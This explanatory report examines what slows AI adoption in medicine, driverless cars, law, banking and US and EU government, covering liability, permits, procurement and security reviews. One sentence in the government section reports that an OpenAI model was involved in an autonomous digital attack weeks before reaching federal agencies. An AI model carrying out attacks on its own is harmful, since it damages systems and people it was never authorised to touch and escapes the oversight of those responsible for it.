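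Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, affects how people use AI because they consider what a court might decide. In a malpractice case, the court usually asks whether the doctor did what a competent colleague would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in the medical journal JAMA in 2019 that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, so its benefits are lost when it would improve on normal practice.

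An experiment gives some reason to doubt that jurors would punish doctors this way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults judge, as jurors might, a doctor who had accepted or rejected advice from an AI. Accepting advice to give standard care made the doctor seem less liable, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Doctors may therefore fear juries more than they need to, although the participants read a short scenario and did not sit through a trial.

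Software makers face liability too. The European Union's revised product liability directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect introduced by its own update.

Differences between jurisdictions add to these obstacles. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. Utah has an office that can relax rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. A company that wants to serve both states needs two versions of its product, or one version that meets the stricter state's rules.

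### Driverless cars in California

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needs permission from two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether its cars may drive with nobody at the wheel, first for testing and then for public use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Waymo received its driverless testing permit in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023. It was also improving its software during that time, so the gap may not all be legal delay. Federal law requires much less in advance. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can investigate afterwards and order recalls.

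Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The injury figure covers Waymo's "rider-only" miles, which are driven with nobody at the wheel.

Even so, California took Waymo's cars off the freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries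 or collisions.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem. In June it filed a recall report saying its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, and it resumed the rides later in the year. The DMV was therefore judging a repair that had apparently not worked.

The ban is compatible with the safety record, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous to a road crew at 65 miles an hour. The 82% figure averages all of Waymo's driverless miles, most of which were probably on city streets, since the company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Whether the ban prevents injuries overall depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways alone. If they are safer there too, the ban may cause some crashes by sending passengers back to human drivers.

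The ban is partly a response to missing capability, since the cars failed to handle closures they should have recognised. But it also stops the many freeway trips they would have completed safely. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and it has given no timetable. The ban covers both the driverless testing permit and the public rides permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so Waymo has to gather that proof with trained specialists behind the wheel.

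The order also affected service outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Street rides continued. The DMV has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but every Waymo car depends on similar software, and a company that kept using it elsewhere after such a finding would find it hard to defend itself if someone got hurt.

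### From a test score to medical practice

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. It coordinates several AI agents that act as a team of virtual doctors (International Business Times, *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases*, 2026). The system starts with only part of the case, chooses which questions to ask and tests to order, revises its ideas as the answers arrive and then commits to a diagnosis.

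MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper version reached 81% on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) lists several limits of the study, which used simulated cases, had physicians work alone rather than in specialist teams, and did not measure whether patients got better. Medical journals also tend to publish unusual cases, which generalists would normally refer to a specialist. The gap on emergency cases, which is smaller but still large, is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

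In April 2026 researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on cases that included real patients' records from an emergency department. It matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). In one case the model correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms.

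Neither result makes it legal for an AI to practise. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will independently assess the same patients, but it hasn't announced a start date. If the system does well in the study, Microsoft would still have to choose a legal route, and there are two main ones.

The easier route is to sell the system as a tool for advising clinicians. Under a 2016 federal law, some software that makes recommendations to clinicians is not a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Microsoft might reach hospitals quickly this way, but a doctor would remain responsible for every decision.

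It is much harder to get permission for an AI system to act without a clinician. In 2018 the FDA first authorised an AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the results. That system, then called IDx-DR, examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Its maker ran a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, for one disease and one kind of image. A system intended to diagnose almost anything would need evidence across a huge range of conditions, and there is no obvious older device it could be judged equivalent to. State law would also have to let it order tests or treatment, and an insurer or company would have to be willing to pay for its mistakes.

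### A tool that hospitals adopted without approval

Hospitals have sometimes adopted AI quickly when they did not have to wait for regulatory review. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, offered a tool that scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. The FDA had not reviewed the tool, and it cost little to integrate because it came inside software the hospitals already owned.

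In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In 63% of comparisons, the tool gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, and chance alone would give 50%.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, and only about one in eight alerts was for a patient who had sepsis. Epic objected that the study did not account for how hospitals tune the tool before switching it on, and the company released a redesigned version in 2022.

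The study covers one hospital and an older kind of prediction software, so it is poor evidence of what today's models can do, but it helps show what an approval process is for. Epic's tool was not capable enough, which each hospital could have discovered by testing it on its own past patients, but many evidently relied on the supplier's figures instead. The FDA did not authorise an AI tool for sepsis until April 2024, when it cleared one from another company, Prenosis. Requiring prior approval would have kept Epic's tool out of use for longer, and patients would probably have lost little.

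### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI take over a clinician's task. In January 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI handles requests to renew prescriptions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The office has to work with the agency that regulates the field to grant such a waiver, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

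Doctronic's AI can renew existing prescriptions from a licensed provider for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. In the first of the programme's three phases, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. The programme was still in that phase about three months after launch, according to the office's account of the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, so headlines about prescriptions without a doctor were premature.

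At that point the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In the reported cases where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

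Doctors on the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in an April letter, writing that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued a day later.

In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) the following month, the office considered whether to require an AI to have access to a patient's existing health records before it renews a prescription. It compared the AI with usual practice in American health care, where the person approving a renewal often has incomplete information too. That comparison seems right, since patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. But a clinician who notices missing information can telephone the patient's usual doctor, and an automated system needs some equivalent.

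By October 2026 Utah's growing programme had pilots with Doctronic and three other companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI), and two of the state's large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The state has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), who could supply the evidence of benefit that the first months lacked.

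Utah has made prior approval faster and easier to reverse, but liability remains. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had bought a malpractice insurance policy for its AI. If insurers start pricing such policies routinely, they may influence which medical tasks AI performs as much as any regulator.

### Banks and law firms

Under guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011, American banks assign staff who did not build a model to test it before the bank relies on it, monitor it afterwards and review significant changes. Banks do not need a regulator's permission for each new model, but government examiners later inspect this work. Testing takes longer when the model belongs to an outside supplier, because the bank cannot see how it was trained. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the bank may finish testing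 a version shortly before it is withdrawn.

Lenders must also tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal. A bank may therefore be unable to use a model that predicts defaults well if it cannot accurately explain why it rejected someone based on the model's output. It could still use the same model to look for fraud.

In legal services, the rules depend on who is using the AI. Lawyers may use a chatbot for research but are responsible for whatever they file in court. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A company that uses AI to offer legal advice directly to the public faces a higher barrier, because most American states forbid anyone but a lawyer to practise law, and their courts ultimately decide what counts as practising law.

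In May 2025 the solicitors' regulator for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The system needs the client's approval for each step and may not suggest case law, where invented citations are a known risk. Named solicitors remain accountable for its work, so the regulator could license a firm built around AI without deciding whether software can be a lawyer.

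### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The duties include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. The Act classes systems by what they are for rather than how capable they are, but it has separate rules for the most capable models.

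None of these duties applies yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports, less than a week before the first of them was due to begin. Another law firm gives the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Hiring tools, credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
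| Part of a regulated product | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's stated reason for postponing the high-risk duties was to have the necessary standards and support in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Businesses had been worried about the old date because there were too few standards and technical guidelines, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. Because the duties were postponed, they cannot explain slow adoption in Europe so far, except where firms held back in anticipation. The postponement gives those firms more time but also prolongs their uncertainty about what compliance will involve.

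Most makers of stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance, while medical devices and many other products are assessed by the outside bodies that already inspect them. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the maker described the change in the original assessment. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This could discourage improvements, because a company can avoid the new duties by leaving an old hiring tool largely unchanged.

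### What the delay buys

A delay can prevent harm from a faulty system, but it also withholds the benefits of a sound one. Suppose a hypothetical diagnostic system would prevent 200 serious injuries a year if it works, but would cause 1,000 a year if it has a hidden fault. A one-year trial would reveal the fault for certain. If p is the probability of a fault, the trial is worthwhile when

1,000 × p > 200 × (1 − p)

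which means when p is more than about 17%.

Now suppose hospitals could notice the fault in ordinary use and switch the system off within a month. Releasing a faulty system would then cause about 83 injuries instead of 1,000, and the trial would be worthwhile only if a fault were more than about 71% likely. Good monitoring can therefore remove much of the need for prior approval.

By this standard, driverless cars are better candidates for early release than the sepsis tool was. Waymo's cars make their mistakes in public, and California acted within six days of the Route 101 incident. The sepsis tool's mistakes were harder to see, because a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed looked much like any other patient who became very ill. The Michigan study of the tool was published two and a half years after the first hospital stays it covered.

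Regulators may not balance the risks of harm and delay well. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026), in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, point out that agencies often suffer more for permitting something harmful than for delaying something useful. If a driverless car hits a road worker, people will know which agency allowed it on the freeway, but nobody can identify the passenger who was hurt in an ordinary taxi because a driverless one was not available. Companies have the opposite bias, since they earn money from early sales and may not pay for all the harm.

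*The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of the total cost of American federal rules. It concluded that the build-up of rules since 1980 had slowed economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. According to Chaudhri and colleagues' summary of the paper, the economy would have been nearly 25% larger in 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, a loss of roughly $4 trillion.

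To get this figure, Coffey and his co-authors used a database that counts restrictive words such as "must" and "shall" in federal regulations and links them to industries. They estimated how investment in 22 industries responded to these counts between 1977 and 2012, using a model in which investment drives growth. They then reran the model with the rules frozen at their 1980 level.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the result. A word count gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a ban. Regulation also tends to follow problems in an industry, so it may be a result of poor performance rather than the cause. In this kind of growth model, even a small error in the effect on investment compounds over three decades. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) used the same database and found that regulation did not explain the decline in new American businesses.

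The estimate also leaves out most of the rules' benefits, because economic output does not include the value of an illness or death avoided. McLaughlin helped build the database and co-wrote *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, so the two works are not independent.

The estimate also covers only federal rules, whereas the states license doctors and lawyers and issue Waymo's permits. Accumulated rules may carry a large cost that nobody sees when judging them one at a time, but the estimate does not measure how much of that cost falls on AI, or how much faster AI would spread without it.

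### Unofficial use

Many professionals use AI without waiting for an approved product. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners in early 2024, and 20% said they had used chatbots such as ChatGPT in their clinical work. More than a quarter of those users had asked for help with possible diagnoses, although no regulator had approved the chatbots for this purpose. The lawyers who submitted invented cases in New York were also using an ordinary chatbot, months after its release.

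Patients and clients can avoid the rules even more easily, because licensing laws restrict who may offer treatment or legal advice but not what people may ask a computer. A general chatbot can therefore answer a question about chest pain while the maker of a specialised product waits for permission to let it answer the same question. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health.

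Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous fits the official systems that diagnose patients, approve loans or drive cars. It fits much less well if adoption includes a doctor who checks a diagnosis on a phone between appointments. A survey of the AI products hospitals had bought would miss that doctor.

But unofficial use changes the work less than one would expect from the number of users. The doctor still sees each patient and signs each prescription, so the clinic treats about as many people as before, even though its staff use AI. Staff who hide their use of a chatbot also cannot connect it to patient records or redesign the clinic's routines around it, the changes that would save the most time.

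Unofficial use also weakens the safety case for strict rules, because a ban on an official tool may lead doctors to use an unofficial one that the regulator cannot monitor. Utah receives monthly reports on Doctronic and can change or stop the pilot. When a doctor privately consults a chatbot, nobody records its mistakes, and patient details may end up with a company that has no agreement with the hospital.

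## What slows governments' own use of AI?

A government agency that wants to use AI mostly needs permission from other parts of the government. Laws and internal rules govern how it spends money, chooses suppliers, protects data and explains its decisions, and most of them were written when software changed slowly.

### One tool's path through a federal agency

Suppose a US agency that pays disability benefits wants software to read claimants' medical records and recommend a decision. A company already sells a product that does this well.

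An agency first needs money. Federal budgeting begins about 18 months before the fiscal year starts, so agencies have to guess that far ahead what AI will do and cost, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They can also apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for such projects. But applicants need detailed multi-year plans and are generally expected to repay the money, which may put managers off.

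The agency then has to award a contract, which federal law generally requires it to do through open competition under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that these contracts can take two years to award. Approval alone can take up to a year. The two-year figure, reported in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), is one department's account of how slow the process can get and is probably well above the average.

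An agency can save time by ordering through an existing contract. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this for software that helps communities plan for disasters, because it would have missed its deadlines if it had waited for a new contract. The existing contract limited which AI terms the agency could add, so the agency could not require the supplier to test the software after the award.

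Before the tool handles real records, a senior official has to accept its security risks in writing, a step called an authorisation to operate. Staff document the safeguards and testers check them before the official decides. This process often takes months, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). If the product runs in the supplier's cloud, the supplier also needs clearance from FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for checking cloud services. Both reviews examine the system at one moment, so a major change usually means another assessment, as it does for medical devices.

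The agency must also assess the effect on privacy. White House policy classes the tool as "high-impact" because its recommendation would be a principal basis for decisions about people's benefits, so the agency must test it before use and write an impact assessment. If the agency wants to survey claimants about the tool, it may need Paperwork Reduction Act approval, which takes six to nine months.

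The tool then has to read the agency's files, which may be in very old systems. The US tax service's main record of individual taxpayers dates from the 1960s. Firms face this integration problem too, but an agency can't close for a month or drop customers with difficult cases while it changes systems.

A shortage of skilled staff slows every step of governments' adoption of AI. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that they struggled to write criteria for judging bids because they lacked technical experts. Brookings found that just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical job postings the federal government has published since 2016 mentioned AI skills.

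Finally, claimants who lose their benefits can appeal and eventually sue. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, judges weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. An agency that can't explain an AI's recommendation will find it hard to show that the risk of error is low. In 2016, after about four years of litigation, a federal judge ruled that Idaho's formula for setting disabled people's care budgets, which was far simpler than a modern AI model, violated due process.

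| Step | Typical time | What statute or the constitution requires | What executive policy or habit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Starts 18 months before the fiscal year | Congress must approve the spending | The internal timetable |
| Procurement | Up to 2 years | Competition, with exceptions | Layers of approval, long lists of requirements |
| Security authorisation | Months | Agencies must protect their systems | The form of the review, repeating checks that another agency has done |
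| Privacy and impact | Weeks to months, or 6–9 months with a public survey | Privacy assessments and notices, approval of surveys | The AI impact assessment |
| Connection to old systems | No standard figure | Little | Decades of postponed replacement |
| Staff and training | Months to hire | Basic hiring rules | Vague job descriptions, low priority for training |
| Legal challenge | Years | A fair process and a route to court | How well the agency records its reasons |

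An agency that took the first two steps one after the other could spend three and a half years on them. In practice, agencies overlap the steps or use money and contracts they already have. Congress requires competition and security, but not a two-year contracting process, so the executive branch could remove much of the delay without a new law.

### How much AI governments use

Most civilian agencies publish a yearly list of their AI uses. Brookings counted 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 across 41 agencies in 2025. GAO examined 11 agencies and found that their listed uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose ninefold between 2023 and 2024.

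However, among the listed 2025 uses for which agencies reported a stage, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet started. The lists also count a deployed tool with ten users the same as one with ten thousand. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical software, occasionally more than once. But the lists also leave out some of the heaviest users, because the Defense Department and intelligence agencies do not have to report.

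Use is also very uneven across agencies. Five agencies accounted for over half of all entries. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 uses in health and medical services alone, while the Social Security Administration, which runs the largest benefit programmes, listed 17 for delivering services and processing benefits. The 11 small agencies that reported had 60 entries between them.

Britain's National Audit Office found a similar gap between trying AI and relying on it. Of the 87 government bodies it surveyed in late 2023, 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, while 70% were piloting or planning uses. Those figures are three years old and certainly too low now, but the obstacles to adoption change more slowly. In the survey, 62% of the bodies named access to good data as a barrier.

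In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated in 2024, and that 21 of the 72 highest-risk ones still had no money for repairs. AI needs good data, and the committee was concerned that much of the government's data is of poor quality and locked in these outdated systems.

### Attempts to shorten the path

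In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. In the announcement (White House, 2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in adoption.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, issued by the budget office's director (Vought, 2025), gave large agencies 180 days to publish plans for removing barriers to AI use. It let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risks of an AI use, exempted small, short pilots from the rules for high-impact AI, and allowed waivers where a rule would seriously obstruct critical work. But security authorisation remained a separate process, so the benefits tool in the example would still go through both reviews. The exemption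 for pilots may also encourage agencies to leave tools at the pilot stage, where there is less paperwork.

The memoranda probably caused little of the growth in listed uses. The total roughly tripled in the year before they were issued and rose by 69% in the year they were issued. Clearer reporting instructions inflated both increases, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no acceleration.

M-25-22 also directs agencies to share what they learn from buying AI. A year later, GAO found that none of the four agencies it studied was systematically collecting those lessons. Veterans Affairs, for example, had dropped a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, because the improvement did not justify the cost. The department did not write down the lessons, although it was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

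Government-wide purchase deals have probably removed more work. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to agencies for $1 for the first year. The GSA also built USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try several models. The purchase deals save each agency from negotiating its own price, but they do less for the benefits tool, which would still need access to case files and its own impact assessment.

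Security clearance for cloud services is getting faster too. A new process called FedRAMP 20x drops the requirement that a supplier first find an agency to sponsor it. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to complete the full process at the level closest to the old "moderate" one. More certifications are on the way, but only one company had done so about 19 months after the memoranda.

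Agencies can also get new models through a product that already has clearance. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies this way in August 2026, through ChatGPT Enterprise. Kelley notes that one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. FedRAMP mainly checks how a cloud service protects data, so it does not replace testing what a model might do.

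The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has gone much further. On 9 January 2026 its secretary ordered it to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). The order sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials who refuse a request for data from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. The department should be using the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, notes that this 30-day target will be a primary criterion in future purchases.

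So far, results are slower than these targets. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million staff and contractors, with Google's Gemini. Officials said other models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Adding a new supplier is harder than updating an existing one, so this is not a direct test of the 30-day target. But it suggests that an order from the top cannot by itself make security testing quick.

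Anthropic's Claude never joined the portal because the company and the Pentagon disagreed over permitted uses, not because of paperwork or the model's capabilities. Anthropic wanted contract terms ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being allowed any lawful use. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that this was illegal.

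Automating the security checks may help more than waiving them. In October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which lets suppliers test their code against Army standards and get results almost immediately, even before they bid for a contract. An Army official quoted by Mitchell says the aim is to make the process more accessible without lowering the requirements. The project is too new to have a track record.

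### Why defence moves faster than a benefits office

Even with these delays, defence is well ahead of the rest of the government. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, puts defence's share of federal AI contracts at 70 to 90%.

Part of the reason is that Congress lets the Defense Department use "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. In July 2025 the department signed four of them with leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. M-25-21 also excludes AI in national security systems.

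No member of the public has a right to appeal against a logistics plan that a staff officer drafts with a chatbot, but a benefits office makes millions of decisions about named people, each of whom may demand reasons and a hearing. Military leaders also worry about falling behind a rival, whereas a benefits office has no competitor and mostly gets attention when something goes wrong. Brookings found that technologists who succeeded in expanding pilots often credited a supervisor who had explicitly given them room to experiment.

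This advantage is smaller for weapons, where mistakes can kill people and separate rules apply. Moving quickly has also sometimes caused problems. Officials on Maven, a programme that uses AI to analyse imagery, told GAO that the department first funded it without clear requirements and then could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables.

Oversight has not kept pace. As of February 2026, the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, and two months later 29 of its 64 planned efforts were incomplete (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The January order accepts this kind of trade-off, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The order applies this rule both to drafting travel forms, where it may be right, and to software that helps to choose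 targets, where it is much riskier.

### Can a slow state oversee fast technology?

Vaintrob thinks slow adoption is itself dangerous. If companies use advanced AI and regulators do not, officials may be unable to understand what the companies are doing or respond in time. Power could also shift to whoever uses AI, including private firms and the parts of government that adopt it first. An agency that delays may later rush to automate during a crisis, with less time for testing and fewer in-house experts.

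She expects the gap to widen, partly because a constant delay can produce a growing gap. If the best AI systems double in usefulness every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, and the government is always one year behind, the difference grows from 1 to 2 to 4. But the government always has half of the companies' ability, so the argument depends on whether oversight requires it to have a certain share of that ability or to stay within a certain distance of it. Half may be enough for a regulator checking a company's accounts but not for one trying to stop an AI-assisted cyberattack.

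Vaintrob favours faster adoption but warns that officials could come to depend on systems that companies control, and that visible adoption by the United States could push other countries into a race. A reader who replied to *The AI Adoption Gap* on the Effective Altruism Forum still wanted a fuller treatment of the downsides, including dependence on companies.

The case for governments automating slowly is that a fault in shared software can recur in every file, whereas a careless caseworker harms only the people whose files they handle. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 benefit recipients. In the Netherlands, tax officials relied partly on a risk-scoring system when they wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned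 over the affair in 2021.

Better AI would probably not have averaged incomes so crudely. But Australian officials also made recipients disprove the debts and continued the scheme despite legal warnings, and a more accurate model would not have corrected that. Appeals and a duty to give reasons exist for such cases, and they take time however good the software is.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because much of the present delay protects nobody. Claimants benefit considerably from testing and appeals, but not from an 18-month budget cycle or a year of contract approvals. The slow process also does not reliably produce the safeguards. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks, though agencies had until April 2026 to document those practices and some may have caught up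 since. Vaintrob's preferred reforms, such as hiring technical staff and letting one agency rely on another's security review, would speed up deployment without removing the protections.

### Will government be last?

In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that strong AI would reach parts of the US government last, since some offices still run software from the 1960s. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected national security agencies to move quickly and the rest of government to move slightly faster than Cowen thought, because voters want more change than they are getting. He suggested that large, established companies might resist more.

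Clark and Cowen were both right that defence would move quickly. For civilian agencies, the inventories partly support each of them. Listed uses have multiplied, but most of those with a known status are still not in regular service. Clark's company sells AI to both governments and established companies, and his comparison of the two remains a guess because nobody has measured established companies in the same way.

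Cowen also said that if the government decided AI could replace half the staff of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, it might first have to hire more people to make the switch. He couldn't see who they would be or what they would cost. Clark replied that the switch would work only once AI was powerful enough to help plan it, and that even then the political will might be lacking. He saw a high chance of a movement to preserve many human jobs in "bureaucratic amber".

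Events since then support Cowen's worry about staff. The Biden administration began a drive to hire AI specialists in late 2023. In early 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, and recent recruits were among the easiest to dismiss. Brookings could not determine how many of these specialists left, but it found only 160 advertisements for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. It also suggested that linking AI to job cuts may have made the remaining staff more reluctant to use it.

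## Has AI spread slowly, and is friction or missing ability the cause?

Most of the AI uses that US agencies listed in 2025 were still pilots or plans. Private firms show a similar gap between having AI and depending on it. Recent survey estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about 20% to about 70%, mostly because the surveys define use differently.

### What counts as use

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses of all sizes. In late April 2026, 19.8% said they had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks, and 23% expected to within six months, as Yu and colleagues report in their study of S&P 500 companies. In these figures, a café owner who asked a chatbot to write a menu counts the same as a company that runs its warehouses with AI.

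The Census figure's apparent doubling in six months, from 10% in October 2025, greatly overstates how much AI use was speeding up, because the bureau changed its question that November. It used to ask about AI in producing goods and services, and it now asks about any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. Under the old question, use rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and by 4 points in the following year.

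Most businesses are also very small, so the share of firms using AI can be far below the share of people who work at such firms. For example, if 16 of 90 firms with five employees each and four of ten firms with 500 employees each use AI, then 20% of the firms use it, but those firms employ 38% of the workers. The actual survey also shows higher use among large firms, with 35.3% of those with at least 250 employees using AI in late March 2026.

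The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that about 20% of firms used AI in 2025, up from about 14% a year earlier. Its figures combine national surveys that generally leave out firms with fewer than ten employees.

Executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) found that about 70% of firms used AI, based on central-bank-sponsored surveys of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (Market Monetarist, 2026) calls it the first representative international study of AI's effects on firms. An executive can truthfully say that a firm uses AI if a few employees use a chatbot, and the question was not limited to the past two weeks.

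Executives in the same study reported using AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. If AI lets someone do three hours' work in those 1.5 hours, it adds less than 4% to the output of a 40-hour week. Such light use helps to explain why, although AI use was widespread, more than 80% of firms in the study saw no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

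Yu and colleagues use a much stricter test, counting a company as using AI in production only if its annual report describes AI at work in its operations with an expected financial result, such as lower costs. FedEx met this test in 2024, while Best Buy, which was training staff to help customers with AI products, counted only as exploring AI. By 2025, 21% of S&P 500 companies had reached production or gone further, up from 5% in 2022. About half of these companies had built AI deeply into the whole business, and two-thirds of those were technology companies.

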